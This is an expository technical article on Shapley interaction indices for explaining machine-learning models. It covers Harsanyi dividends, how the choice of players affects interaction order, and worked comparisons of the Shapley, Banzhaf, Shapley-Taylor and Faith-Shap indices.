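# Shapley interaction indices and the choice of players in attribution

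## Players, coalitions and the order of an interaction

Shapley interaction indices are numbers from cooperative game theory that measure how much the members of a group contribute jointly, beyond what they contribute alone or in smaller groups. Cooperative game theory studies players who form coalitions and share what the coalitions earn. Machine learning researchers use its tools to explain trained models, treating parts of an input as the players and the model's output on that input as the payoff. Simpler attribution methods score each part individually, while interaction methods also score groups of parts. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) used negation to motivate scoring groups. They wrote that in a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, "not" should interact with the "good" or "bad" it modifies, and that the network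 needs fixing if nobody can detect that interaction.

The theory takes the list of players as given, so the analyst has to supply it. The strength, size and number of the resulting interactions depend on that list.

The order of an interaction depends on the choice of players, even when the model and the sentence stay the same. In a simplified example, a model scores how strongly a text indicates heavy rain, and its score for "It was raining cats and dogs" rises by 2 only when the whole idiom is present. (An actual model would also respond to "raining" by itself.) An analyst who works with word pieces, the fragments into which language models cut text, might have seven players: "It", "was", "rain", "ing", "cats", "and", "dogs". The effect needs five of them together, so it is an interaction of order 5. With whole words, there are six players and the effect needs four of them, so the order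 is 4. If the analyst treats the idiom as one unit, there are three players and the effect belongs to one of them alone, so the order is 1 and there is no interaction. Whether an idiom should be one player is a grouping problem that the definitions that follow do not settle.

### The game

A player is a unit that the analyst can switch between present and absent, such as a word, an image patch or a dictionary feature (a direction in a model's activations learned by an auxiliary network, usually a sparse autoencoder). A coalition is a set of players that are present together while all others are absent. With $n$ players there are $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty set $\emptyset$ and the full set $N$. The value function $v$ maps each coalition $S$ to $v(S)$, the model's score when exactly the players in $S$ are present.

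The value function $v$ also depends on the masking rule and the readout. The masking rule determines what replaces an absent player. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a zero vector, an out-of-vocabulary word or the feature's average over the training data. The readout is the number the analyst takes from the model's output as the score, such as a logit, a probability or log-odds. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) masked each variable with a fixed baseline value and used the log-odds of the correct class, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, as the readout. Changing the mask or the readout changes the game. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) call the choice of value function the most significant decision in feature attribution, ahead of the formula that summarises it.

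### From differences to dividends

The simplest question about a game is what one player adds. The discrete derivative for player $i$ in a context $T$, a coalition that does not contain $i$, is

$$\delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

For two players $i$ and $j$ outside $T$ it is

$$\delta_{ij} v(T) = \delta_i v(T \cup \{j\}) - \delta_i v(T).$$

The second expression is the effect of $i$ when $j$ is present minus the effect of $i$ when $j$ is absent. Written out, it adds the scores of $T$ with both players and with neither, and subtracts the two scores of $T$ with only one of them. It is zero if the two do not interact in that context. In the idiom example with words as players, "cats" and "dogs" have a joint effect of 2 in the context {raining, and}, because the idiom is complete only when both are present. In the empty context, their joint effect is 0. Since the joint effect depends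 on the context, a definition of a single interaction between players has to account for the different contexts.

One answer is to use the empty context and to subtract, for each set, everything that smaller sets already explain. That gives the Harsanyi dividend, also known as the Möbius coefficient:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The sign of each term alternates with the number of players in $S$ that the term leaves out. The formula gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ for one player and the two-player derivative at the empty context for a pair. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a recursive form that is easier to compute by hand, in which $a(S)$ equals $v(S)$ minus the dividends of all proper subsets of $S$, including the empty set. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes the dividend as the part of $v$ that the members of a set "create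 jointly and no proper subset" of it creates.

In a small example game with invented numbers, the players are the words "not", "very" and "good", and $v$ is a sentiment score that is positive for praise.

| Coalition | $v(S)$ | $a(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −3 | −5 |
| very, good | 5 | 2 |
| not, very, good | −2 | −1 |

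"Not" and "good" score −1 and 3 alone, which sum to 2. Together they score −3, so the dividend of the pair is −5. "Very" has no effect alone but adds 2 to "good". The six dividends of single words and pairs sum to −1, and the full phrase scores −2, so the dividend of the triple is −1. This is the amount by which "not" changes the joint effect of "very" and "good", which is 2 without "not" and $-2+1+3-1 = 1$ with it.

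The same relation holds in general. The joint effect of a pair in a context is the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of the pair and some or none of the context:

$$\delta_{ij} v(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} a(\{i,j\} \cup R).$$

Nothing gets lost in the passage from values to dividends. For every coalition,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T).$$

This follows from substituting the definition of $a(T)$ into the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain $v(R)$ for one fixed $R$ inside $S$. Each set $T$ between $R$ and $S$ adds $+1$ to the coefficient of $v(R)$ if $T$ has an even number of players beyond $R$, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. If $S$ has $m$ players beyond $R$, the coefficient is $\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k}(-1)^k = (1-1)^m$. This is 0 for every $m$ above 0 and 1 when $R = S$, so the right-hand side equals $v(S)$. In the table, for example, the dividends of {very,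 good} and its subsets sum to its value, $0 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 5$. No other numbers have this property, because the recursion determines each dividend in turn, starting from the smallest set.

John Harsanyi introduced dividends to find a bargaining solution for games in which players cannot transfer payoff to one another. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart dates that solution to papers from 1959 and 1963. The name Möbius comes from the inversion formula that Gian-Carlo Rota generalised in 1964.

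### Order, sparsity and density

The order of an interaction is the number of players in the interacting set. The top order of a game is the size of the largest set with a nonzero dividend; *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* calls a game $d$-additive if its top order is at most $d$. The table's game has top order 3. The analyst separately sets an order cap, the largest set size that an explanation may include, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the order of explanation. If the cap is 2 and the top order is 3, the explanation must either assign the triple's dividend to smaller sets or omit it.

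Sparsity is the number of non-negligible interactions, and a game is sparse when it has few of them. Density is the same number as a share of all $2^n$ sets. The table's game has five nonzero dividends among eight sets, a density of 5/8. Exact zeros are rare in games measured on real models, so the count needs a threshold. Ren and colleagues call sets with considerable dividends salient and those with dividends near zero noisy.

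The rain example has one nonzero dividend whichever players the analyst picks, but its density is 1/128 with word pieces, 1/64 with words and 1/8 with the idiom as one player. Most of the apparent sparsity with word pieces comes from the additional sets that the extra players create.

### Pure AND games

The rain example is the simplest game with an interaction. A pure AND game for a set $S$, which game theorists call a unanimity game and write $u_S$, has value 1 when every player of $S$ is present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero dividend is $a(S) = 1$. The rain score is 2 times the pure AND game of the idiom's words. Ren and colleagues use a similar case, the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which the words "take", "it" and "easy" together produce the meaning "calm down". Masking any one of them removes that contribution. An effect that needs every member of a set is called an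 AND interaction.

Every game is a weighted sum of pure AND games, as Lloyd Shapley already noted in his paper of 1953. Take a game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which an analyst can always arrange by subtracting the empty coalition's score from every other. For a given coalition $T$, the game $u_S$ pays 1 exactly when $S$ lies inside $T$, so the inversion formula says the same thing as

$$v = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} a(S)\, u_S.$$

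The weights are the dividends, and they are unique because the only way to get the zero game from pure AND games is to give them all weight zero. (Otherwise, take a smallest set with a nonzero weight. On that coalition, its proper subsets contribute nothing because their weights are zero, and the AND games of sets not contained in it are worth zero, so the total equals the nonzero weight.) The pure AND games therefore form a basis for all games, just as three perpendicular directions form a basis for space. If a method is linear, meaning that it respects sums and multiples of games, then what it does with pure AND games determines what it does with every game. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this to prove the uniqueness of their own index.

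Ren and colleagues state the inversion formula as a theorem about neural networks, and present it as a guarantee that a graph of AND interactions faithfully encodes the network's inference on an input. The formula is correct, but it holds for any table of $2^n$ numbers, including random ones, so every model can be described in terms of ANDs, however it computes its output. They also claim that a small number of dividends is enough to approximate the output on all masked versions of the input. Unlike the formula, this claim could have turned out false, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

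### The Shapley value

Before anyone scored groups, Shapley asked what a single player should expect from taking part in a game. His value has a simple description. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and credit each player with the change in $v$ at the moment of arrival. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average credit of player $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; \delta_i v(S).$$

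The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Shapley justified his value axiomatically, and *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists his three conditions. Symmetry requires that relabelling the players only relabels their values, and linearity requires that the value of a sum of games is the sum of their values. Efficiency requires that if a coalition $T$ alone determines the payoff, so that $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$, its members' values add up to $v(T)$. Later authors usually split efficiency into two conditions, requiring that all the players' values add up to the payoff of the full set and that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.

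According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved that his value is the only one to meet the axioms on superadditive games, those in which two disjoint coalitions always earn at least as much together as apart. A model's scores need not meet this condition. The score for "not very good" breaks it, because "not" and "good" earn a total of 2 separately and −3 together. The uniqueness result still applies, since *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) states it for all games on a fixed set of players.

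The link with dividends is short. In a pure AND game for $S$, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $S$ arrives. Each member is equally likely to be the last, so each has a Shapley value of $1/|S|$, and players outside $S$ have none. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) reaches the same shares from the axioms alone, since the members of $S$ are interchangeable, the others never matter, and the total has to be 1. Every game is a sum of pure AND games weighted by dividends, and the value is linear. Hence

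$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the players who create it, a result that Il Idrissi and colleagues credit to Harsanyi's 1963 paper. In the table's game, "very" gets half of the 2 that it creates with "good" and a third of the triple's −1, which makes $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. Averaging over the six arrival orders gives the same value, because "very" changes the score by 0 in three orders, by 1 in two and by 2 in one, for an average of $\tfrac46$. "Not" gets $-1 - \tfrac52 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac{23}{6}$ and "good" gets $3 - \tfrac52 + 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac76$. The three values sum to −2, the score of the full phrase.

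Equal division is one of many rules in what Il Idrissi and colleagues describe as the Harsanyi set. The others divide each dividend by different non-negative weights, and all of them distribute the full payoff. Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the classical axioms help much in choosing a rule for explaining a model. Any division among single players loses information, whatever the weights. For example, a game without any interaction, in which the three words contribute $-\tfrac{23}{6}$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac76$, has the same Shapley values as the table's game, which has a large negative interaction between two words. Interaction indices are designed to distinguish such games.

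### Two meanings of "order"

The word "order" has a second meaning in this literature. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies what it calls multi-order interactions, where the order $m$ is the size of the context in which the analyst tests a pair. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ as the average of $\delta_{ij}v(T)$ over all contexts $T$ that contain exactly $m$ of the other players, so $m$ runs from 0 to $n-2$. In the paper's example, the pair is the two eyes of a face, and the context is $m$ other parts of the picture. $I^{(m)}$ concerns only two players, however large $m$ is.

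The two notions differ even in easy cases. With the six words of the rain sentence as players, the pair "cats" and "dogs" takes part in one interaction, of order 4 and strength 2. In a game where those two words produce the 2 by themselves, the interaction has order 2.

| Context size $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I^{(m)}$, four-word idiom | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| $I^{(m)}$, the two words alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

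For $m = 2$ there are six possible contexts, and only {raining, and} completes the idiom, which gives $2/6$. Larger contexts contain the two missing words more often. At $m = 4$ the context is everything else in the sentence, and the two games look alike. A high value at large $m$ can therefore come from small interacting sets as well as large ones. $I^{(m)}$ equals a dividend only at $m = 0$, where it is the dividend of the pair itself.

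Zhang and colleagues note that, for a context $\{a, b\}$, the measure mixes the contributions of $\{i,j\}$, $\{i,j,a\}$, $\{i,j,b\}$ and $\{i,j,a,b\}$. They also propose a "purified" version, which averages the dividends of only the sets that contain both players and exactly $m$ others. Purified order $m$ therefore corresponds to order $m + 2$ when order means set size.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) applied the unpurified measure to image classifiers such as ResNet and to small networks for tabular data. They found strong values when the context held fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the players, and weak values around one half. They concluded that networks rarely learn interactions among a medium number of variables, but this does not follow in terms of dividends. If all the dividends that involve a given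 pair had the same sign, the size of $I^{(m)}$ could never fall as $m$ grows, because a larger context only includes more of them. A dip in the middle therefore implies that some sets of three or more players have dividends of the opposite sign, which cancel part of what the smaller sets contribute. This is different from medium-sized sets having no dividends.

Both kinds of order are numbers of players. In Deng and colleagues' image experiments, $m$ is a number of patches, because there were too many pixels to treat each one as a player. In their census data, $m$ is a number of columns, and since there were twelve columns, a "middle" order meant about six. In the rain sentence, treating "rain" and "ing" as separate players changes the values of $I^{(m)}$ for "cats" and "dogs" to 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 4/5 and 2. If the whole idiom is one player, "cats" and "dogs" are no longer separate players, so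 their interaction can't be tested.

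## The main interaction indices and how they differ

Dividends describe a game exactly, but a game with $n$ players has $2^n$ of them. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 dividends, far too many to read, but only 20 single words and 190 pairs. An interaction index gives one score to each set of players up to the order cap. The main indices differ in how they handle any dividends of sets above the cap, which they either fold into the scores of smaller sets or drop.

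### What the indices share

The four indices below share the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. Linearity and symmetry carry over from the Shapley value but apply to the scores of sets. Under the dummy axiom, if a player adds the same amount to every coalition, every set of two or more players that includes that player must score zero. Roubens and Grabisch (1999) built their account of interaction on these three axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*.

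The axioms leave little freedom of form. The joint effect of a set $S$ in a context $T$ follows the same pattern as the joint effect of a pair:

$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} a(S \cup R).$$

Any index that satisfies the three axioms is a weighted sum of these joint effects over all contexts, with weights that depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, credit this result to Grabisch and Roubens. If the weights are also non-negative and sum to 1, the score is an average joint effect over randomly drawn contexts. The dividend puts all the weight on the empty context.

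The averages are easier to compare if we assume that each player outside $S$ is present with probability $x$, independently of the others. In the pure AND game of three players, two players have a joint effect of 1 if the third is present and 0 if not, so the average joint effect of a pair is $x$. With a cap of 2, all four indices score pairs this way, but they differ in how $x$ is chosen.

### The Shapley interaction index

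Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the idea to Guillermo Owen, who defined a score for pairs. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets. For a set $S$ of $s$ players, with $t$ for the size of the context,

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \frac{1}{n-s+1} \sum_{t=0}^{n-s} \binom{n-s}{t}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |T| = t}} \delta_S v(T).$$

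The weights amount to drawing the size of the context first, with every size from 0 to $n-s$ equally likely, and then drawing a context of that size. In terms of the coin, every $x$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a single player the formula gives the Shapley value. In terms of dividends it becomes

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

Each pair in the three-player AND therefore gets 1/2, and each single player gets 1/3. (A reader who looks the index up in Gevaert and Saeys (2024), *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, will find a different formula under its name. That formula belongs to the chaining index, another extension of the Shapley value, which would give each pair 2/3.)

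Two further axioms single out this index. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) restates them from the 1999 paper. The first, efficiency, applies only to single players, as it does for the Shapley value. The second, the recursive axiom, defines the scores of larger sets from those of smaller ones. For any member $j$ of $S$, the score of $S$ must equal the score of the remaining members in a game where $j$ is always present, minus their score in a game where $j$ is always absent. In the game with $j$ present, a coalition $T$ is worth $v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(\{j\})$, so that the empty coalition is worth zero.

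The three-player AND illustrates the axiom. If player 2 is always present, players 1 and 3 are left with a two-player AND, in which player 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If player 2 is always absent, every coalition earns 0, so player 1's Shapley value is 0. The interaction score of players 1 and 2 is the difference, $\tfrac12 - 0 = \tfrac12$.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

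$$I_{\mathrm{B}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

The Banzhaf interaction index uses a fair coin, with $x = 1/2$ throughout, to decide whether each other player is present. A pair in the three-player AND gets 1/2, because the third player is present half the time. A single player gets 1/4, the probability that both others are present. The index still satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the recursive axiom, but a rule about merged pairs replaces efficiency. The scores of single players are Banzhaf values, which need not sum to the full payoff.

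The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices differ most when there are many players. The Banzhaf index includes each other player in the context with probability 1/2, so nearly all contexts contain about half of them. The Shapley interaction index draws that probability uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives every context size the same total weight. In a ten-player AND, a pair interacts only when all eight other players are present, so its Banzhaf score is 1/256 while its Shapley interaction score is 1/9.

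### The Shapley-Taylor index

In machine learning, Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted a different kind of efficiency because they treated an explanation as a breakdown of the model's score into main effects and interaction effects. They required that the scores of all sets up to the size cap, including single players, sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This condition is usually called interaction efficiency.

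For $k$ as the order cap, their index is

$$I_{\mathrm{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} a(S) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

Sets below the cap keep their dividends. The score of a set $S$ at the cap is its joint effect given the players who arrive before every member of $S$, averaged over all orders in which the players can arrive. In the three-player AND with a cap of 2, the third player arrives before both members of a pair in one third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3. Single players get 0.

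The index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and collects the rest in a remainder. In the index, the derivatives at the empty coalition give the scores for sets below the cap, and the remainder goes to the sets at the cap. For these sets, the probabilities $x$ have density $k(1-x)^{k-1}$, which gives more weight to small contexts when $k$ is at least 2.

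Interaction efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom don't determine a unique index when the cap $k$ exceeds 1, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom. It requires that in the pure AND game of a set $T$, every proper subset of $T$ scores zero unless its size equals the cap. In the three-player AND with a cap of 2, each single player therefore scores 0. The pair scores must sum to 1 by interaction efficiency, so by symmetry each pair scores 1/3. More generally, the dividend of a set $T$ larger than the cap is split equally among its $\binom{|T|}{k}$ subsets of size $k$.

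### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues approached the problem as one of approximation. A list of scores also predicts the value of every coalition, as the sum of the scores of the sets inside it. Their index, Faith-Shap, is the list whose predictions have the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{I} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \le k}} I(T) \Bigr)^{2}, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

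The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the predictions must match their values exactly, which gives interaction efficiency. With a cap of 1 and the same weights, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues therefore see Faith-Shap as the natural extension of the Shapley value to sets. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only index defined by a weighted fit of this kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and interaction efficiency.

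The three-player AND can be solved by hand. All six coalitions of one or two players have equal weight and a true value of 0. Let $x$ now be each single player's score and $y$ each pair's score. The scores must sum to 1 for the full coalition, so $3x + 3y = 1$ and $y = \tfrac13 - x$. The predicted value is $x$ for a coalition of one player and $2x + y = x + \tfrac13$ for a coalition of two. The sum of squared errors, $3x^2 + 3(x+\tfrac13)^2$, is smallest at $x = -\tfrac16$, which makes $y = \tfrac12$.

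For larger games there is a closed formula in the dividends:

$$I_{\mathrm{FS}}(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|} \frac{|S|}{k+|S|} \binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\; a(T).$$

The sign factor alternates with each step in set size below the cap. For sets whose size equals the cap, the score is an average joint effect over random contexts. For pairs under a cap of 2, the coin's bias $x$ has density $6x(1-x)$, which favours contexts of middling size. Scores for single players under the same cap are not averages of this kind, because they can include negative weights. In a three-player game, a single player's score is 5/6 of what the player earns alone, plus 1/6 of what the player adds to each of the others, minus 1/6 of what the player adds to both together.

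The regression form also meant that Faith-Shap could be estimated with fewer model evaluations. On 15-word film reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 to reach a given accuracy on the pair scores, against about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has since reported exact scores for 20 players in under ten seconds, up to 85 times faster than an existing library, though the method still needs the value of every coalition.

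### The same AND game in four lists

The results for the three-player AND with a cap of 2 are:

| Index | Each single player | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the scores in the last two lists sum to 1, the value of the full set. The single-player scores of the Shapley interaction index already sum to 1, so adding the pair scores gives a different total. The Banzhaf single-player scores sum to 3/4.

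In a three-player AND, the Shapley interaction index, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap all give each pair 1/2, because each index includes the third player with an average probability of 1/2. The three indices differ when there are more players. In a four-player AND, each pair gets 1/3 from the Shapley interaction index, 1/4 from Banzhaf, 3/10 from Faith-Shap and 1/6 from Shapley-Taylor.

Faith-Shap gives single players negative scores here, even though no player in this game ever lowers the payoff, because the scores are coefficients of a fitted formula. If each pair scored 1/2 and each single player scored 0, the formula would predict 1/2 for two players, who actually earn 0, and 3/2 for three, who earn 1. Subtracting 1/6 per player lowers these predictions to 1/6 and 1. The effect grows with the size of the AND. In an AND of $t$ players, the pair scores sum to $3(t-1)/(t+1)$ and the single scores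 to $-2(t-2)/(t+1)$, which approach 3 and −2 for large $t$.

Shapley-Taylor gives no negative scores here but predicts coalition values less accurately. It gives 1/3 for any two players, and its total squared error over the six smaller coalitions is 1/3, twice that of Faith-Shap.

### Eleven people and one task

Tsai and colleagues made their case against the other indices with a game of eleven people who work on a task. One person alone earns nothing. A group $S$ of two or more earns

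$$v(S) = |S| - p \binom{|S|}{2}.$$

Each member contributes 1, and each pair costs $p$ on average because two people sometimes fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. With a cap of 2 they obtained these scores:

| Index | One person, $p=0.1$ | One pair, $p=0.1$ | One person, $p=0.2$ | One pair, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
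| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |

At $p = 0.2$, Shapley-Taylor predicts zero for every group, although a group of five earns 3. One person alone earns nothing, so the single scores are 0. All eleven together earn $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$, so the pair scores must sum to 0, and by symmetry each of them is 0. The earnings of groups of intermediate size don't affect this result. Faith-Shap predicts about 2.86 for a group of five, but it predicts 0.95 for one person alone, when the true value is 0.

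The zero that the Shapley interaction index gives to pairs at $p = 0.1$ also has a simple source. When all players are alike, the recursive axiom reduces the score of a pair to

$$\frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(\{j\})}{n-1},$$

with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Eleven people earn 5.5, ten people earn 5.5 and one person earns nothing, so the score is 0. As with Shapley-Taylor, the intermediate groups cancel out.

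Defenders of Shapley-Taylor can answer the criticism of its single scores by pointing out that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the interaction distribution axiom to keep higher-order interactions out of lower-order terms. A single score below the cap is meant to measure what a player does alone, and in this game a player alone does nothing. Tsai and colleagues accept that zero is the right value for that quantity, but they want the single score to measure a different quantity that also covers larger groups.

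The reply doesn't fix the problem with the pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the scores for sets at the cap include the contributions of all larger sets, and that only a higher cap, which makes the explanation longer, reduces this mixing. In the eleven-person game these contributions cancel completely, so a reader sees only zeros and can't tell that anything is missing.

The game has order 11, not 2 as Tsai and colleagues describe it. Because one person alone earns nothing, every pair has a dividend of $2 - p$ and every larger set of $s$ people has a dividend of $(-1)^s s$, so triples get −3, groups of four get 4, and the full set gets −11. If one person alone could earn 1, the dividends would be 1 for each person, $-p$ for each pair and 0 for everything else. That game differs from the actual one on only 11 of 2,048 coalitions.

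This is a good argument for Faith-Shap, and a better one than a game of order 2 would have provided. Dividends are computed from the smallest coalitions up, so one unusual rule about people working alone affects the dividends of all 2,036 larger sets. A fit over all coalitions mostly ignores the exception. As a result, Faith-Shap's score for a pair, −0.091 at $p = 0.1$, has the opposite sign to the pair's dividend of 1.9. The dividend is positive because two people who would each earn nothing alone gain by working together. The score is negative because two people in a larger group add slightly less together than the sum of what each would add separately.

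A second example from Tsai and colleagues depends on the same difference. Eleven members of a family can each manage a wind turbine, and after the second turbine, each one brings in more than the one before because building costs fall. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, the Shapley interaction index −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. Tsai and colleagues count the negative scores as errors. But the first turbine costs nothing to build and brings in 3, while the values in their table imply a total of only about 1.8 for two turbines. The second turbine therefore loses money, and an index that gives weight to the smallest coalitions reflects that loss.

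### What efficiency buys

Gevaert and Saeys explain that game theorists could do without interaction efficiency because game theory's main task is to divide a payoff among players, and the Shapley interaction index's scores for single players already divide it in full. A pair's score is extra information, and it would make no sense to pay the players individually and then again as a pair. Nobody is paid in machine learning, but an analyst may want to attribute part of a model's output to one word and part to a combination of words, in which case the parts should sum to the whole.

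Without that constraint, the scores can grow out of proportion to the game's value. In a pure AND game of $n$ players, the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index sum to $n/2$, although the game's value never exceeds 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that there is no simple correction, because the inflation depends on the size of the interacting set. They also examine the majority game, which has value 1 when at least half of the players are present. With three players, every pair scores 0 and the triple scores −2. As the number of players grows, the sum over all sets diverges and alternates in sign, while the value with all players present stays at 1.

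An analyst can restore the total by subtracting half of each player's pair scores from the player's Shapley value. Dhamdhere and colleagues try this on a model that sums three features and $c$ times their product. They object that the resulting main effects can be negative, although each feature contributes 1 alone. By their definition the main effect is $1 - c/6$ (they print $1 - c/3$), so it is negative once $c$ exceeds 6. Faith-Shap gives the same scores for this model, so the objection applies equally to it.

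Interaction efficiency also makes the scores depend on the cap, because a different list of scores must then sum to the same payoff. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores of a pair stay the same under every cap, so an analyst can compare explanations of different lengths. Efficiency alone guarantees little, since it constrains only the sum for the full coalition, and the list of zeros in the eleven-person game satisfies it. Faith-Shap is useful because it also fits all the other coalitions.

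### Which extra axiom is natural

Every index needs an axiom beyond linearity, symmetry and dummy, and proponents of different indices find each other's extra axioms contrived. Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom serves only to guarantee uniqueness, because it determines the scores of larger sets from those of single players. Fujimoto and colleagues, who work with the same indices, call it "tailor-made". This criticism is fair about the axiom's role in the proof, but the axiom's content is ordinary. For a pair, it compares one player's value with and without the other, as the joint effect $\delta_{ij}$ does in a single context.

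More importantly, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices without the recursive axiom. They instead use a condition on partnerships, which are sets whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present. The interaction within a partnership must equal the value of the partnership when it acts as one player. A critic who rejects the index because of the recursive axiom must therefore also explain what is wrong with this condition or with the scores themselves.

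Tsai and colleagues object that the interaction distribution axiom "inordinately favors the topmost interactions" and leaves the lower scores with information from the empty context only. That context is often the least realistic one. For a language model, it is a text with every other word masked, and a score computed there may be a poor guide to the word's role in a full sentence. But under the axiom, each score below the cap is a dividend and means the same thing in every game, an advantage that its critics overlook.

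Faith-Shap also rests on an extra assumption. Tsai and colleagues say that they "merely require" faithfulness, but this restricts the choice to weighted least-squares fits, and the result still depends on the weights. The same paper defines Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all coalitions equally and does not satisfy interaction efficiency. In the three-player AND, Faith-Banzhaf gives each pair 1/2, each single player −1/4 and the empty set 1/8, and its predictions are off by exactly 1/8 for every coalition. Its total squared error over all eight coalitions is 1/8, against 1/6 for Faith-Shap, which has to match the empty and full coalitions exactly. Faith-Shap is unique among faithful indices only if the analyst also requires interaction efficiency, although Kim and Lee call it the unique faithful index.

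No axiom settles which contexts an explanation should cover. An analyst who wants to know what two words do by themselves needs the dividend. Someone who wants to predict the model's score on partly masked sentences has reason to prefer a fit whose weights match the sentences of interest. The Shapley interaction index is suited to measuring how much one player's share depends on another's presence.

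### What a pair score shows under a cap

The order cap looks like a limit on the length of the report, but for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap it also changes the scores on the list. The eleven-person game at $p = 0.1$ gives a clear case:

| Score of one pair | Cap 2 | Cap 3 | Cap 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.113 | −0.113 | −0.113 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
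| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | 0.003 | 1.9 |

With a cap of 3, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair its dividend and assigns the remainder to the triples, at −0.6 each. Faith-Shap's pair score changes sign because the formula now has a triple term that can fit part of the curve. Once the cap reaches the top order, both indices return the dividends. Because the sign of a Faith-Shap score can depend on the cap, an analyst who uses it to report that two features "interact negatively" should state the cap.

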